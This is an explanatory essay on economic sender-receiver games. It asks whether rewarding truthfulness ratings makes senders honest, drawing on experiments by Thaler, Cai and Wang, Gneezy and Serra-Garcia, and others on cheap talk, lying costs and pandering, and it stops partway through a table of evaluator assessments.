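# Do truthfulness ratings make people honest? How senders distort messages for receivers who want to believe

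## Messages, beliefs and ratings: the concepts needed

A sender-receiver game is a model of communication between someone who knows a fact, the sender, and someone who does not, the receiver. Economists use such games to study advice, advertising and news. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, Thaler (2023) ran one as an online experiment about American politics. One of its questions concerns crime in Texas, the only state that directly compares the crime rates of US-born citizens and undocumented immigrants. Between 2012 and 2018, the violent felony rate among US-born citizens there was 213 per 100,000. The sender learns whether the rate among undocumented immigrants was higher or lower, then sends one of two messages, either that the answer is greater than 213 or that it is less. The receiver reads the message and states how likely it is to be true, which is his truthfulness rating. Often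 the sender knows which party the receiver supports, and some senders earn more when the rating is higher.

Thaler expected Republicans to want the higher answer to be true and Democrats the lower one. If the true rate is below 213, a Republican is a misaligned receiver, meaning that his party favours the false answer. A sender who expects him to distrust the truth may earn a better rating by lying.

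A reward for high truthfulness ratings could keep senders honest, if receivers tend to believe the truth when they hear it. It could also lead senders to repeat what receivers already think, or to say what receivers would like to be true. Thaler found that senders with the reward lied more often, and the puzzle is when and why that happens. Social media companies have tried broadly similar schemes. In 2015, Facebook began letting users report news as false, and Thaler notes that by 2018 it had begun to give users a credibility score based on the news they shared.

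### Beliefs before and after a message

The receiver's prior is the probability he gives to an answer before he reads any message, and π is his prior on the higher of the two answers. His posterior is the probability he gives to an answer after he reads the message. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for getting from prior to posterior, weights the prior on each answer by how likely that answer was to lead to the message he received.

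Suppose a receiver's prior is 0.4 that the Texas rate is above 213, and he thinks senders tell the truth four times in five whatever the answer. He could receive a "greater than" message because the rate is above 213 and the sender is honest, which has probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, or because the rate is below 213 and the sender is lying, which has probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The probability that the message is true is therefore 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73. For a "less than" message, the same calculation gives 0.48 / 0.56, or about 0.86. With only two possible answers, a message is true exactly when the answer it names is correct, so an honest truthfulness rating, written a, equals the receiver's posterior for that answer.

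This receiver trusts one message more than the other even though he thinks senders are equally honest in both cases. The difference comes entirely from his prior, not from his wishes.

The doubtful number in the example is the sender's honesty rate of four times in five. The receiver cannot just assume a rate, because the sender chooses how honest to be and may choose with the rating in mind. Game theorists handle this with the idea of an equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing only their own, where the receiver's beliefs follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule. In a truthful equilibrium, the sender always reports the true state and the receiver trusts the report. In a pooling equilibrium, the sender sends the same message whatever the state, so the receiver learns nothing from it. One game can have both, and the theory often does not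 settle which of them people will play.

### Talk that costs nothing

*Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) defines talk as cheap when the players' payoffs depend on the true state and the receiver's action, but not on the message itself. In a signalling game, the message also affects the payoffs. The textbook example of a signal is a university degree, which gives employers some information about ability because earning it takes an able student less effort than a weak one, whereas saying "I am able" takes both the same effort.

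Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk can carry some information even when the sender and receiver have different aims, and that the amount depends on how far apart their preferences are. In a simple example, the state is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The sender sees the state and sends a message, and the receiver then picks a number as his action. The receiver wants the action to equal the state, while the sender wants it to be 0.1 higher. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and their own target.

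Exact reports cannot work here. If the receiver took them at face value, a sender who saw 0.5 would report 0.6, and a receiver who understood this would stop taking reports at face value. But a vaguer language can work. Let the sender say only "low" or "high", with a boundary at some state c. On hearing "low" the receiver picks the middle of the lower interval, c/2, and on hearing "high" he picks the middle of the upper one, (1 + c)/2. A sender exactly at the boundary has to be indifferent between the two words, since otherwise senders just to one side of it would switch. Her target, c + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two actions:

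c + 0.1 = c/2 + 1/4, which gives c = 0.3.

The receiver then chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from each. A sender at 0.2 wants 0.3 and does better by saying "low", while a sender at 0.4 wants 0.5 and does better by saying "high". Neither of these two would gain by lying, even though there is no penalty for it.

The sender cannot use a third word here. Wolitzky (2024) derives the rule in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course: each interval must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three intervals would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and only 1 is available. Closer preferences allow better communication because a smaller bias leaves room for more messages. With a bias of 0.02, five messages are possible, while at 0.25 or above only one is possible, and it conveys no information.

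Both players gain from the coarse language. If the receiver learns nothing, he chooses 0.5 every time, and his average squared error is about 0.083. With the two words, it falls to about 0.031, and the sender's expected loss falls by the same amount. But the game also always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores the message and the sender, knowing this, has no reason to say anything informative.

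### When lying has a price

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, lists several reasons why most people treat lying as costly: an audit may expose a false report, falsifying accounts takes time and money, and experiments suggest that many people dislike lying for its own sake. He kept Crawford and Sobel's set-up but subtracted a cost from the sender's payoff, kC(t′, t), where t is the true state, t′ is the state she claims and k is the weight she gives to the cost of lying. In the main case, this cost is zero when she tells the truth and rises at an increasing rate as her claim moves further from it. When k is zero, the model reduces to cheap talk.

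When k is above zero, the game becomes a signalling game, because the same claim carries a different penalty for different senders. Someone whose true state is 0.7 loses little by claiming 0.8, whereas someone at 0.2 loses a lot. A high claim is therefore some evidence of a high state.

In Kartik's model, senders exaggerate despite the cost of lying. Those in the lower part of the range claim to be somewhat higher than they are, but the receiver expects this and marks their claims down to recover the truth. A sender who stopped exaggerating would hurt herself, because the receiver would mark down her honest claim too. Senders near the top run out of higher claims to make, so they bunch at the maximum and the receiver can no longer tell them all apart. Behaviour approaches truth-telling as k grows very large, while bunching spreads across almost the whole range as k shrinks towards zero. Kartik's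 example is a stock analyst whose employer has a business relationship with the company she reviews. The more her pay depends on accurate recommendations, the higher her k and the less she should inflate them.

Thaler's rating game has the simplest cost of this sort. There are only two answers, so every lie is the same size, and the sender gets a fixed benefit τ, her honesty preference, whenever she tells the truth. Whether she lies, and so gives up τ, depends on how much the lie adds to her rating and on γ, the weight of the rating in her payoff.

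### How a rating differs from other actions

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender cares about the receiver's action because it affects her. The analyst's employer, for example, wants clients to buy the stock. A sender who earns money from a truthfulness rating doesn't need the receiver to think the Texas crime rate is high or low, and nothing he does afterwards affects her. She is equally content for him to be certain of either answer, as long as it is the one she sent. She therefore has no equivalent of the fixed bias of 0.1 that prevented exact reporting, which is why a reward for ratings looks at first like a reward for honesty.

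If such a sender distorts her message, it must be because of her guess about which message the receiver will believe. The game is therefore useful for isolating the effect of rewarding credibility, but it is somewhat artificial, since people who post political news often want to persuade as well. Thaler's interpretation of the rating is still plausible: a receiver who finds a sender truthful may come back for more of her news, or like and share the message.

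Ratings are only worth studying if receivers report what they believe, and Thaler pays them by a quadratic scoring rule so that they will. A receiver who gives the rating a earns 1 − (1 − a)² if the message is true and 1 − a² if it is false. The penalty is the square of the distance between his rating and the fact, counting a true message as 1 and a false one as 0. If he privately believes the message is true with probability p, his expected earnings are

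p[1 − (1 − a)²] + (1 − p)(1 − a²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (a − p)².

Only the last term depends on his rating, and it reduces his expected earnings least when a = p. If his belief is 0.7, he earns 0.79 on average with a rating of 0.7. He earns 0.70 on average if he rounds up to 1, because he has a 0.3 chance of earning nothing, and 0.75 if he hedges with a rating of 0.5.

A linear rule would not reward honest ratings. Suppose the receiver earned his rating, a, for a true message and 1 − a for a false one. If he believed the message was true with probability 0.7, he would expect to earn 0.58 by rating it 0.7 and 0.70 by rating it 1. Anyone who thought a message even slightly more likely to be true than false would therefore do best to rate it 1. In the experiment, the quadratic rule pays in chances of winning a $100 bonus instead of a $10 one, so a cautious receiver has no reason to move his ratings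 towards the middle.

Unlike the receiver's pay, which depends on the facts, the sender's pay rises linearly with the receiver's rating and does not depend directly on whether the message was true.

### Wanting an answer to be true

The scoring rule gets receivers to report their beliefs honestly, but it does much less to make those beliefs well founded. A receiver who has talked himself into a belief of 0.9 will rate the message 0.9 in good faith. This kind of self-persuasion is called motivated reasoning, in which people process information in a way that favours conclusions they would like to be true. In *The case for motivated reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished it from reasoning in which people simply want to be accurate. Accuracy goals lead people to the beliefs and strategies they consider most appropriate, while directional goals lead them to the ones most likely to yield the conclusion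 they want. She argued that people can reach a desired conclusion only so far as they can construct a seemingly reasonable justification for it.

Motivated reasoning is easy to confuse with a strong prior because both often shift ratings in the same direction. On the Texas question, Thaler's Republican receivers gave the "greater than" answer an average prior of 56 percent, and his Democratic receivers gave it 35 percent. If senders are again honest four times in five, the Bayesian calculation above implies that a Republican with the average prior should rate a "greater than" message at about 0.84, and a Democrat at about 0.68. Perfect updating would therefore produce a partisan gap of about 15 percentage points, so a gap between the parties' ratings is poor evidence of motivated reasoning.

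The comparison that matters holds the prior fixed. Let a Republican and a Democrat both start at 0.4 and hold the same view of the sender's honesty. As Bayesians they must both rate the "greater than" message at 0.73. If the Republican says 0.80 and the Democrat 0.65, their priors cannot account for the difference. (The prior may itself be a product of earlier wishful thinking, but the definition concerns what people do with new information.)

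In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2024) built an experiment on this logic. Subjects first give the median of their beliefs about some quantity, the number they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. A source that may or may not be truthful then tells them that the answer is above or below that number. Each subject has in effect stated a prior of one half that the answer is above the median, so a Bayesian would learn nothing from the message's direction about whether to trust the source. Subjects' politics still affected their trust, on immigration, crime, climate change and several other topics. So a sender who wants a high rating has reason to find out a receiver's party even when she already knows his prior.

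## The view that ratings keep senders honest

People who expect others to judge their honesty have a reason to be honest, and a larger reward for high ratings should make them try harder. Thaler's rating game gives this argument some support when the receiver is a Bayesian with no stake in the answer.

### Why truth is always an equilibrium

The two possible answers are the high and low states, and the corresponding messages are "high" and "low". The sender earns γa, plus τ if her message is true, and Thaler assumes τ is above zero.

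Suppose the receiver expects the truth in both states. He gives either message a rating of 1, so the sender earns γ + τ if she tells the truth and γ if she lies. She therefore tells the truth, and the receiver was right to expect it. This argument works for any π and any γ. Even a receiver who starts out 95 percent sure of the high state will fully believe a "low" message, because in this equilibrium only a sender who has seen the low state sends one. A large reward for ratings does no harm either, since the truth already earns the highest possible rating.

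Neither player can do better than this. The sender can never earn more than γ + τ, and the receiver earns the maximum of 1 under the quadratic rule by rating every message correctly.

Truth-telling should also persist if senders occasionally lie. Suppose they always tell the truth in the high state but sometimes say "high" in the low state too. The receiver then has some doubt about "high" messages and rates them below 1, but he still rates "low" messages 1 because only honest senders send them. A sender who sees the low state gets γ + τ for telling the truth and less than γ for lying. Lying therefore increases the relative advantage of honesty, so senders should stop lying. This is probably the best theoretical argument for rewarding credibility.

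### An equilibrium in which the receiver learns nothing

The game can also have a pooling equilibrium in which the sender always sends "high" and the receiver rates the message at his prior, π. With π = 0.7, τ = 1 and γ = 2, the sender earns 2 × 0.7 + 1 = 2.4 in the high state, where the message is true, and 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 in the low state, where it is false. Truthful play would pay her 3 in both states. The receiver's expected earnings are 0.79, compared with 1 under truthful play, and 30 percent of the messages he reads are false.

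A sender in the low state could tell the truth instead and gain τ. If a "low" message would get a rating of r, her payoff from telling the truth would be 2r + 1. She keeps lying if that is no more than 1.4, so r can be at most 0.2. In general, r can be at most π − τ/γ. Ratings can't be negative, so pooling on "high" is possible only when τ/γ is at most π. Here τ/γ is 0.5, so the condition holds.

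The rating of 0.2 reflects an off-path belief, a belief about a message that nobody sends in equilibrium. Bayes' rule doesn't determine beliefs after an event with probability zero, so the definition of equilibrium allows the receiver to believe anything. Here he has to believe that a person who says "low" has probably seen the high state and is lying.

That belief is strange, because a sender in the high state earns 2.4 by saying "high" and could earn at most 2 by saying "low", even if the receiver trusted her completely. A sender in the low state could go from 1.4 to as much as 3. A receiver who considered which sender could gain from switching would conclude that a surprise "low" message is true and rate it near 1, so the pooling equilibrium would no longer hold. Game theorists call this test the intuitive criterion. With a larger γ, the high-state sender might also gain from switching,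 but only at a rating above π + τ/γ, whereas the low-state sender gains at any rating above π − τ/γ. The surprise message would therefore still suggest the low state. Thaler leaves such refinements aside for simplicity, and real receivers may not reason this carefully, but pooling with a Bayesian receiver looks fragile.

The role of γ is a more serious problem for the view. If γ is 1 in the example, τ/γ is 1 and pooling on "high" is impossible. It becomes possible once γ reaches about 1.43. Pooling on "low" requires τ/γ to be at most 1 − π, so it becomes possible once γ reaches about 3.33. If γ is zero, a sender with any honesty preference always tells the truth, because nothing else affects her payoff. In this model, a rating incentive therefore can't make anyone more honest, and it can make bad equilibria possible.

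Ratings would have to help by offsetting some other temptation to lie. Suppose someone offers the sender a bonus b for lying. If the receiver trusts both messages fully, a lie earns the same rating as the truth, so she lies whenever b is larger than τ, however large γ is. Ratings can discourage her only if receivers rate lies lower than truths, which requires information besides the message.

### How much people dislike lying

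There is good evidence that τ is well above zero for many people. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies in which subjects could profit by lying and nobody could catch an individual liar. In a typical study, a subject rolls a die in private and reports the number, and higher numbers pay more. The experimenters can't tell whether any single report is true, but they know what a large set of honest reports should look like.

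The data cover 44,390 subjects in 47 countries. Abeler and colleagues put all the reports on one scale, where −1 is the lowest-paying report, 0 is what honest reporting would earn on average, and +1 is the highest-paying report. The average would be +1 if people cared only about money, but it was 0.234. When the top payment is a dollar, subjects take home about 62 cents on average, compared with about 50 for honest reporters and a dollar for subjects who always make the highest-paying report. They give up roughly three-quarters of what they could gain by lying, and raising the stakes to as much as $50 hardly changes this.

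Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments, with more than 1,600 subjects, to find out why. In one, subjects drew from an urn, and the share of high-paying draws was either 10 or 60 percent. The proportion of subjects who lied upwards was almost 30 percentage points higher when high draws were common. A wish to look honest can explain this, because a high report arouses less suspicion when many people really do draw high, whereas a dislike of lying alone would not vary with the odds. Subjects also exaggerated less when a computer recorded the draw and the experimenters could check it. Only two of the models the team considered fitted all the evidence, and both combine a preference for being honest with a preference for being seen as honest.

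In the rating game, only the preference for being honest belongs in τ. The wish to be seen as honest acts more like an unpaid rating incentive and adds to γ. It may lead senders to tell the truth when someone can check, but to say whatever sounds plausible when nobody can. There is a hint of this in the die-roll studies, where subjects report the second-highest number more often than one time in six. Some of them apparently choose a lie that pays a little less because it looks a little more honest. But the wish to be seen as honest can't fully explain how people report, because models in which people care only about their reputation for truthful reporting often predict that everyone will make the same report, and this never happened in the 90 studies.

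### Do senders tell the truth when someone is listening?

In cheap-talk experiments, unlike the die-roll studies, a receiver has to decide whether to believe the sender. Here too, senders reveal more information than they would if they cared only about money and expected others to do the same.

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's theory on students at UCLA. A computer drew 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed the number to the sender, who sent a message about it. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9 and earned most if it matched the number. The sender earned most if the action was higher than the number by d. The table compares the correlations in the most informative equilibrium with those in the data.

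| Gap d | Number and message: predicted | Number and message: actual | Message and action: predicted | Message and action: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| 1.2 | 0.750 | 0.896 | 0.866 | 0.924 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.734 | 0.707 | 0.794 |
| 4 | 0.000 | 0.391 | 0.000 | 0.542 |

Communication got worse as interests diverged, as the theory predicts. But with a gap of 4, where only babbling is an equilibrium, messages still carried information, and receivers relied on them too much. Receivers averaged 65.84 points, when they could have expected 71.59 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Senders earned more than the theory predicts, and a session of 31 rounds showed no clear sign of learning. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese subjects.

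A liar's messages can also be informative, so this may not be further evidence of honesty. Suppose a sender with a gap of 4 expects the receiver to take her at her word. When she sees a 1 she says 5, and when she sees a 3 she says 7. A receiver who knew she added 4 could work out the true number. In Cai and Wang's data for this gap, 44 percent of the messages of "5" came from senders who had seen a 1, and 29 percent from senders who had seen a 5. That looks like a mixture of simple liars and truth-tellers. Cai and Wang explain it by differences in strategic sophistication, with some senders just telling the truth, some receivers just believing what they are told, and more sophisticated players responding to them.

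In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) asked senders for their reasons. In their main treatment, 160 students in Hong Kong played in teams of two. The sending team saw a colour, blue or green, and could say "blue", "green" or "either". Before choosing, each member wrote to their teammate about how they expected the receivers to react and what the team should say. Counting "either" as true, 80 percent of the messages were true, although in equilibrium the messages should convey no information. Of the true messages, 93 percent were the most profitable choice given what the sender expected of the receivers. Research assistants read the written reasons and found a concern with payoffs in 95 percent and a wish to be truthful for its own sake in 6 percent.

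Much of this truth-telling did not go against the sender's interests, because sender and receiver wanted the same action when the colour was blue. When it was green, their interests conflicted, and only 4 percent of messages named the colour correctly, while 43 percent were lies and the rest were "either". Honesty carried over to some extent between tasks, as students who were truthful in a die-roll task sent true messages in the colour game 89 percent of the time, against 75 percent for the others. Lafky and colleagues nevertheless conclude that honesty in a setting without a receiver is a weak guide to honesty with one, and their evidence is a good reason not to read Cai and Wang's correlations as a measure of τ.

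This weakens the appeal to conscience more than it weakens the case for ratings. A sender who tells the truth because she expects to benefit is the kind of sender a rating incentive should influence, as long as she expects receivers to believe the truth.

### The belief that truth persuades

Most people do seem to expect listeners to believe lies less often than truths. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) described everyday conversations to 1,011 Americans and asked whether the listener would believe a statement if it was true and if it was a lie, worded identically. When a guest praised a friend's cooking, 98 percent thought the friend would believe sincere praise and 71 percent thought he would believe insincere praise. When a car seller said that no dog had travelled in the car, 46 percent thought the listener would believe it if it was true and 27 percent if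 it was a lie.

They then tested how accurate such beliefs are. Each of 100 students in San Diego recorded two 30-second videos, one describing a real *New York Times* story and one describing a made-up event. Students could earn $10 for each video that convinced a receiver. They expected receivers to believe 67 percent of the true videos and 51 percent of the false ones. Online receivers, who earned money for judging correctly, believed 56 percent of the true videos and 52 percent of the false ones. The students were roughly right about their false videos but overestimated how often their true ones would be believed, so they expected a gap of 16 percentage points when the actual gap was 4.

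In the rating game, a sender with this belief sees the incentive as a reward for honesty. If she expects a rating of 0.67 for the truth and 0.51 for a lie, she thinks telling the truth is worth τ + 0.16γ more to her than lying. A larger reward gives her a stronger reason to be honest, and she could resist a bonus for lying that was larger than τ.

In a third experiment, 276 students chose whether to make a true or a false video under four payment schemes. One scheme paid $10 if a receiver believed the video, whether or not it was true, which is very close to Thaler's rating incentive. Under this scheme, 94 percent chose to make a true video, compared with 90 percent when the $10 didn't depend on the receiver. The difference is not statistically significant, and 90 percent left little room for improvement, but the reward for credibility didn't make students less honest.

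The other two schemes doubled the payment for a false video to $20. When the money was guaranteed, only 18 percent of senders told the truth. When they had to convince a receiver to get it, 67 percent did. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia take this as a sign that people tell the truth partly because they think it persuades. That is probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. With guaranteed payment, a lie brings in an extra $10. If senders had to be convincing and thought truth and lies each had a 50 percent chance of success, a lie would bring in only $5 more on average. With the beliefs that students reported in the second experiment, it would bring in $3.50 more. Making the payment uncertain therefore accounts for $5 of the $6.50 fall in the gain from lying, and the belief that the truth is more convincing accounts for only $1.50. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's explanation of the choices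 also relies on a moderate dislike of lying and on risk aversion.

If the belief is wrong, as the second experiment suggests, a rating incentive that seems to add 0.16γ to the value of honesty adds only about 0.04γ. With $10 at stake, that is 40 cents instead of $1.60. Senders who learned this wouldn't necessarily start lying, because honesty would still earn slightly more and τ would still count. But the incentive would do little to stop them from lying if someone paid them to. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia add that people who overestimate the power of truth may do too little to make their true statements credible.

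The belief may also be weaker in Thaler's setting. The students had to invent a story on the spot, and Gneezy and Serra-Garcia acknowledge that the truth may have seemed more convincing because it was easier to tell. The students were also on video, where a sender may hope that her face and voice will show her sincerity. Thaler's senders choose between two fixed sentences that look the same whether true or false.

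### What receivers would have to be like

A sender tells the truth when γ times the rating she expects for it, plus τ, is at least γ times the rating she expects for a lie, that is, when lying would raise her expected rating by no more than τ/γ. With τ = 1 and γ = 2, she stays honest as long as a lie would raise it by no more than 0.5. With γ = 10, she lies if the gain is more than 0.1.

Receivers who trust every message completely meet this condition, because lies then have no advantage, but complete trust is a demanding assumption. The Bayesian receiver in the Texas crime example rated "greater than" at 0.73 and "less than" at 0.86. If "greater than" is correct, a lie is rated 0.13 higher than the truth, and a sender whose γ is more than about eight times her τ will lie.

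Ratings can make senders more honest only if receivers rate true messages above false ones. Receivers could do this if they knew something about the facts, could check them, or could tell from the sender's manner whether she was lying. The true message has to get the higher rating from the particular receiver on the particular question, even when he finds the truth surprising or unwelcome. A small average advantage for true messages is not enough, because the sender knows which question she is answering and may know a good deal about her audience.

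## The view that senders report what receivers already believe

A sender who knows what a receiver expects to hear can often seem more credible by saying it, even when the receiver is rational and has no stake in the answer. He has little besides his prior beliefs to judge her message by. If she foresees this, she has a reason to pander by shifting her message away from what she knows and towards what he believes or wants to believe. In the simplest version of the argument, what he wants to believe plays no role, and a reward for credibility makes her repeat what he already believes.

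Economists developed this view mostly by thinking about employees, forecasters and newspapers, whose audiences want to know how able or impartial they are. Thaler's receivers instead rate a single message, so the results need some adapting to fit his setting.

### Employees who echo the boss

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have an incentive to agree with their supervisors when firms evaluate performance subjectively. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* describes the set-up. A boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best value for a design parameter. An employee can investigate, and the harder she works, the more accurate her estimate will be. The boss has his own, rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn more about the number than these two estimates, he can reward her only for coming close to his.

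Suppose a worker's pay falls with the square of the distance between her report and her boss's estimate. She then does best to report her best guess of his estimate. If she has no idea what he thinks, that guess is the same as her best guess of the true number, so she reports honestly. But if her measurements point to 100 and she has heard him mention 80, she will report something near 80. Her report then largely repeats his own opinion, even if he badly wants to know the true number.

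He could remove the temptation by paying a flat wage, but then she would have no financial reason to investigate. Prendergast found that firms may accept this and use flat wages to keep their workers honest.

A receiver who rates a message he can't check is in much the same position as the boss. In Thaler's game, dropping the reward would do no harm, because the sender learns the fact without effort. Journalists, however, have to find their facts, and a reward for credibility may be part of why they look.

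### Trying to look well informed

In what economists call reputational cheap talk, a sender's message has no direct effect on her payoff, but she wants the receiver to think she is well informed or unbiased. An example with invented numbers shows how wanting to look informed leads a sender to pander.

State A has a prior of 0.7 and state B a prior of 0.3. Half of all senders know the state, while the other half know nothing and flip a coin. The receiver can't tell them apart, and each sender wants him to think it likely that she is informed. Suppose first that they all report what they see, whether that is the state or the coin. Informed senders then say A with probability 0.7 and uninformed ones with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the sender is informed is

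0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5) = 0.583 if she says A, and

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375 if she says B.

Before the sender spoke, the receiver thought there was a 0.5 chance that she knew the facts. Saying A raises that estimate and saying B lowers it because he has noticed that people who know the facts say A more often than people who are guessing, not because he prefers A.

An informed sender who has seen B would therefore do better to lie, unless the receiver may find out. Let q be the probability that he later learns the state. If he learns that her report was right, he believes she is informed with probability 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.667. If he learns that it was wrong, he knows she was guessing. Her expected reputation is 0.667q + 0.375(1 − q) if she tells the truth and 0.583(1 − q) if she lies, so telling the truth is better for her only when q is at least about 0.24.

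A modest chance of exposure is therefore enough to keep the informed sender honest, but not the uninformed one. The uninformed sender expects A to be right 70 percent of the time, so she prefers to say A whatever her coin shows and however high q is. Even if the receiver always learns the state, her expected reputation is 0.467 if she says A and 0.2 if she says B.

These figures assume the receiver thinks everyone reports what they see, whatever senders actually do. A receiver who knew that uninformed senders prefer A would give less credit for saying A and more for saying B. If every uninformed sender said A, he would know that anyone who said B was informed. In equilibrium, uninformed senders may therefore mix between A and B. When q is 0.5, in one equilibrium they say A about 80 percent of the time and informed senders all tell the truth. An equilibrium with truthful informed senders exists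 for any q above zero, and in it uninformed senders always say A once q passes about 0.92.

The pandering in this equilibrium does not harm the receiver. If a sender always reports A, she is wrong only 30 percent of the time, compared with half the time if she flipped a coin. Senders harm the receiver when they suppress real evidence, as an informed sender does if she expects the receiver to trust A more and is unlikely to be caught.

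*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) applies similar reasoning to news outlets. A reader who is unsure of a newspaper's quality thinks better of it when its reports fit what he already believes, so a newspaper that wants a reputation for quality slants its reports towards its readers' priors. The paper illustrates slant with coverage of a 2003 firefight in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News opened with the number of Iraqis that American forces had killed, while Al Jazeera stressed that commanders had no proof of it. In their model, slant is weaker when readers are likely to get independent evidence of the truth, which corresponds to a higher q. Slant can also leave everyone worse off, including the newspapers.

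### Why honest forecasts are hard to sustain

In the example, senders know whether they are informed. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) begins with experts who don't know how good they are. An expert sees a signal about the state and sends a message. The evaluator then observes the true state and judges the expert's ability by comparing the state with the message. The expert cares only about this judgment.

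Their simplest case has two states and two signals. Suppose the average expert's signal is right 75% of the time. If the prior on the high state is 0.8 and her signal points to the low state, Bayes' rule still gives the high state a probability of 0.2 / 0.35, or about 0.57. She is more likely to turn out right if she says "high", so she does. With a prior of 0.7, the same signal lowers the probability to 0.44, and she does better to report it honestly. In this case, truth-telling can be an equilibrium only if the prior on the likelier state is no higher than the average expert's accuracy, here 0.75. Above that, the only equilibrium outcome is pooling, and the evaluator learns nothing from her even though he always finds out the true state afterwards.

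Honesty becomes even harder when signals can take a continuous range of values. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2 percent, but a forecaster's own data point to 4 percent. If the shared expectation and her data are equally reliable, her best estimate is 3 percent. The evaluator will think her able if her data turn out to be close to actual growth, so she wants him to believe that her data showed 3 percent. If he expects forecasters to report their raw data, she says 3 percent. If he expects them to report their honest best estimate, she says 2.5 percent, because that is the best estimate of someone whose data showed 3 percent.

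If the evaluator learned to correct for this shading, the forecaster would shade further. In Kartik's model, lying itself makes senders worse off, which restrains them, but a forecaster who cares only about her reputation has no such restraint. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that full honesty is impossible for almost all priors and almost all ways of valuing a reputation.

They describe two special exceptions. In one, there is no prior information about the state, so the expert has nothing to pander to. In the other, an expert's signal is either exactly right or pure noise, and there are so many possible states that noise has no chance of matching the truth by luck. The expert can then be right only by reporting what she saw.

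Some information usually gets through in a coarser form, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. For example, the forecaster may be able to credibly report whether her data are above or below 2 percent, because someone whose data showed exactly 2 would be indifferent between the two messages. In a related model, Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Professional Advice* (2002) found that experts send at most two messages in equilibrium, however many messages are available. The published version (2006) quotes a remark from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that economists predict the direction of events better than their magnitude.

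A rational evaluator isn't misled, because he knows what "above 2" means in equilibrium and adjusts his beliefs correctly. He loses information but makes no systematic error. An evaluator who takes forecasts at face value could be misled, however, and Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the temptation to shade forecasts may explain what happens in practice when evaluators are not fully rational.

Experts who know their own ability have another reason to distort their forecasts. Able forecasters have better data, so they depart from the consensus more often. If the evaluator expects honest best estimates, a forecaster can look able by exaggerating, and the woman with an estimate of 3 percent would want to announce more than 3. The direction of the distortion therefore depends on what the evaluator expects. Competition doesn't necessarily make experts more honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that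 caring about one's reputation relative to rivals can leave behaviour unchanged. However, *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) shows that an expert can be truthful when a judge has to choose between two speakers.

Thaler's senders know the right answer, so they have no reputation for knowledge to protect. A receiver can still suspect them of lying, and how strongly he does depends on his prior, as in the Texas crime example. He rates the message without first seeing the true answer, so he is like a receiver with a q of zero. Senders who only guessed at his prior would have a reason to lie, which is one rival explanation of Thaler's data.

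### A laboratory test

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the theory at Bocconi University in Milan. Each of the 94 participants was either a reporter or an evaluator for all 64 rounds, with new pairs in each round. Each round used a ball with a shell and a core, each of which could be blue or orange. The core's colour was the state of the world, but the reporter saw only the shell. Half the time the ball came from an informative urn, where shell and core always matched. Otherwise it came from an uninformative urn, where the shell gave no clue to the core. The reporter didn't know which urn the ball came from.

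She then reported the shell's colour to the evaluator, who saw the core and stated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter earned one euro cent for each percentage point of this probability, while a scoring rule rewarded evaluators for accuracy. To keep the task simple, reporters could lie only after seeing an orange shell. Meloso and colleagues used the strategy method, in which subjects state a choice for every situation before learning which one they are in. Each reporter therefore chose in advance between always saying "blue" and reporting the shell truthfully.

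The main treatment set the share of balls with a blue core at either 60 or 80 percent. A reporter's signal was right 75 percent of the time on average, so the limit for truth-telling was again a prior of 0.75. Honesty could therefore be an equilibrium with 60 percent blue cores but not with 80 percent.

Once they had some experience, reporters chose the truthful plan 49 percent of the time with the weaker prior and 37 percent with the stronger one. The difference is statistically significant and in the direction the theory predicts. But reporters lied surprisingly often with the weaker prior, where even quite unsophisticated players should have been honest if they expected evaluators to trust them. In Cai and Wang's experiment, by contrast, senders revealed more than the theory predicts.

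Reporters also differed widely, which the averages don't show. About 41 percent lied most of the time under both priors, and 30 percent were mostly truthful under both. Only 15 percent followed the theory, telling the truth with the weaker prior and lying with the stronger one. The mostly truthful group gave up money, because with the stronger prior, saying "blue" after an orange shell raised the assessment by about 10 percentage points, or 10 cents a round. Meloso and colleagues suggest that a dislike of lying may explain this group's choices.

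Evaluators had trouble working out what the reporters were doing. The table compares the evaluators' average assessments after a "blue" report with those a Bayesian who knew how often reporters were truthful would have made.

| Share of blue cores | Core after a "blue" report | Average assessment | Bayesian assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Blue (report correct) | 54% | 57% |
| 60% | Orange (report wrong) | 35% | 40% |
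| 80% | Blue (report correct) | 56% | 55% |
| 80% | Orange (report wrong) | 30% | 44% |

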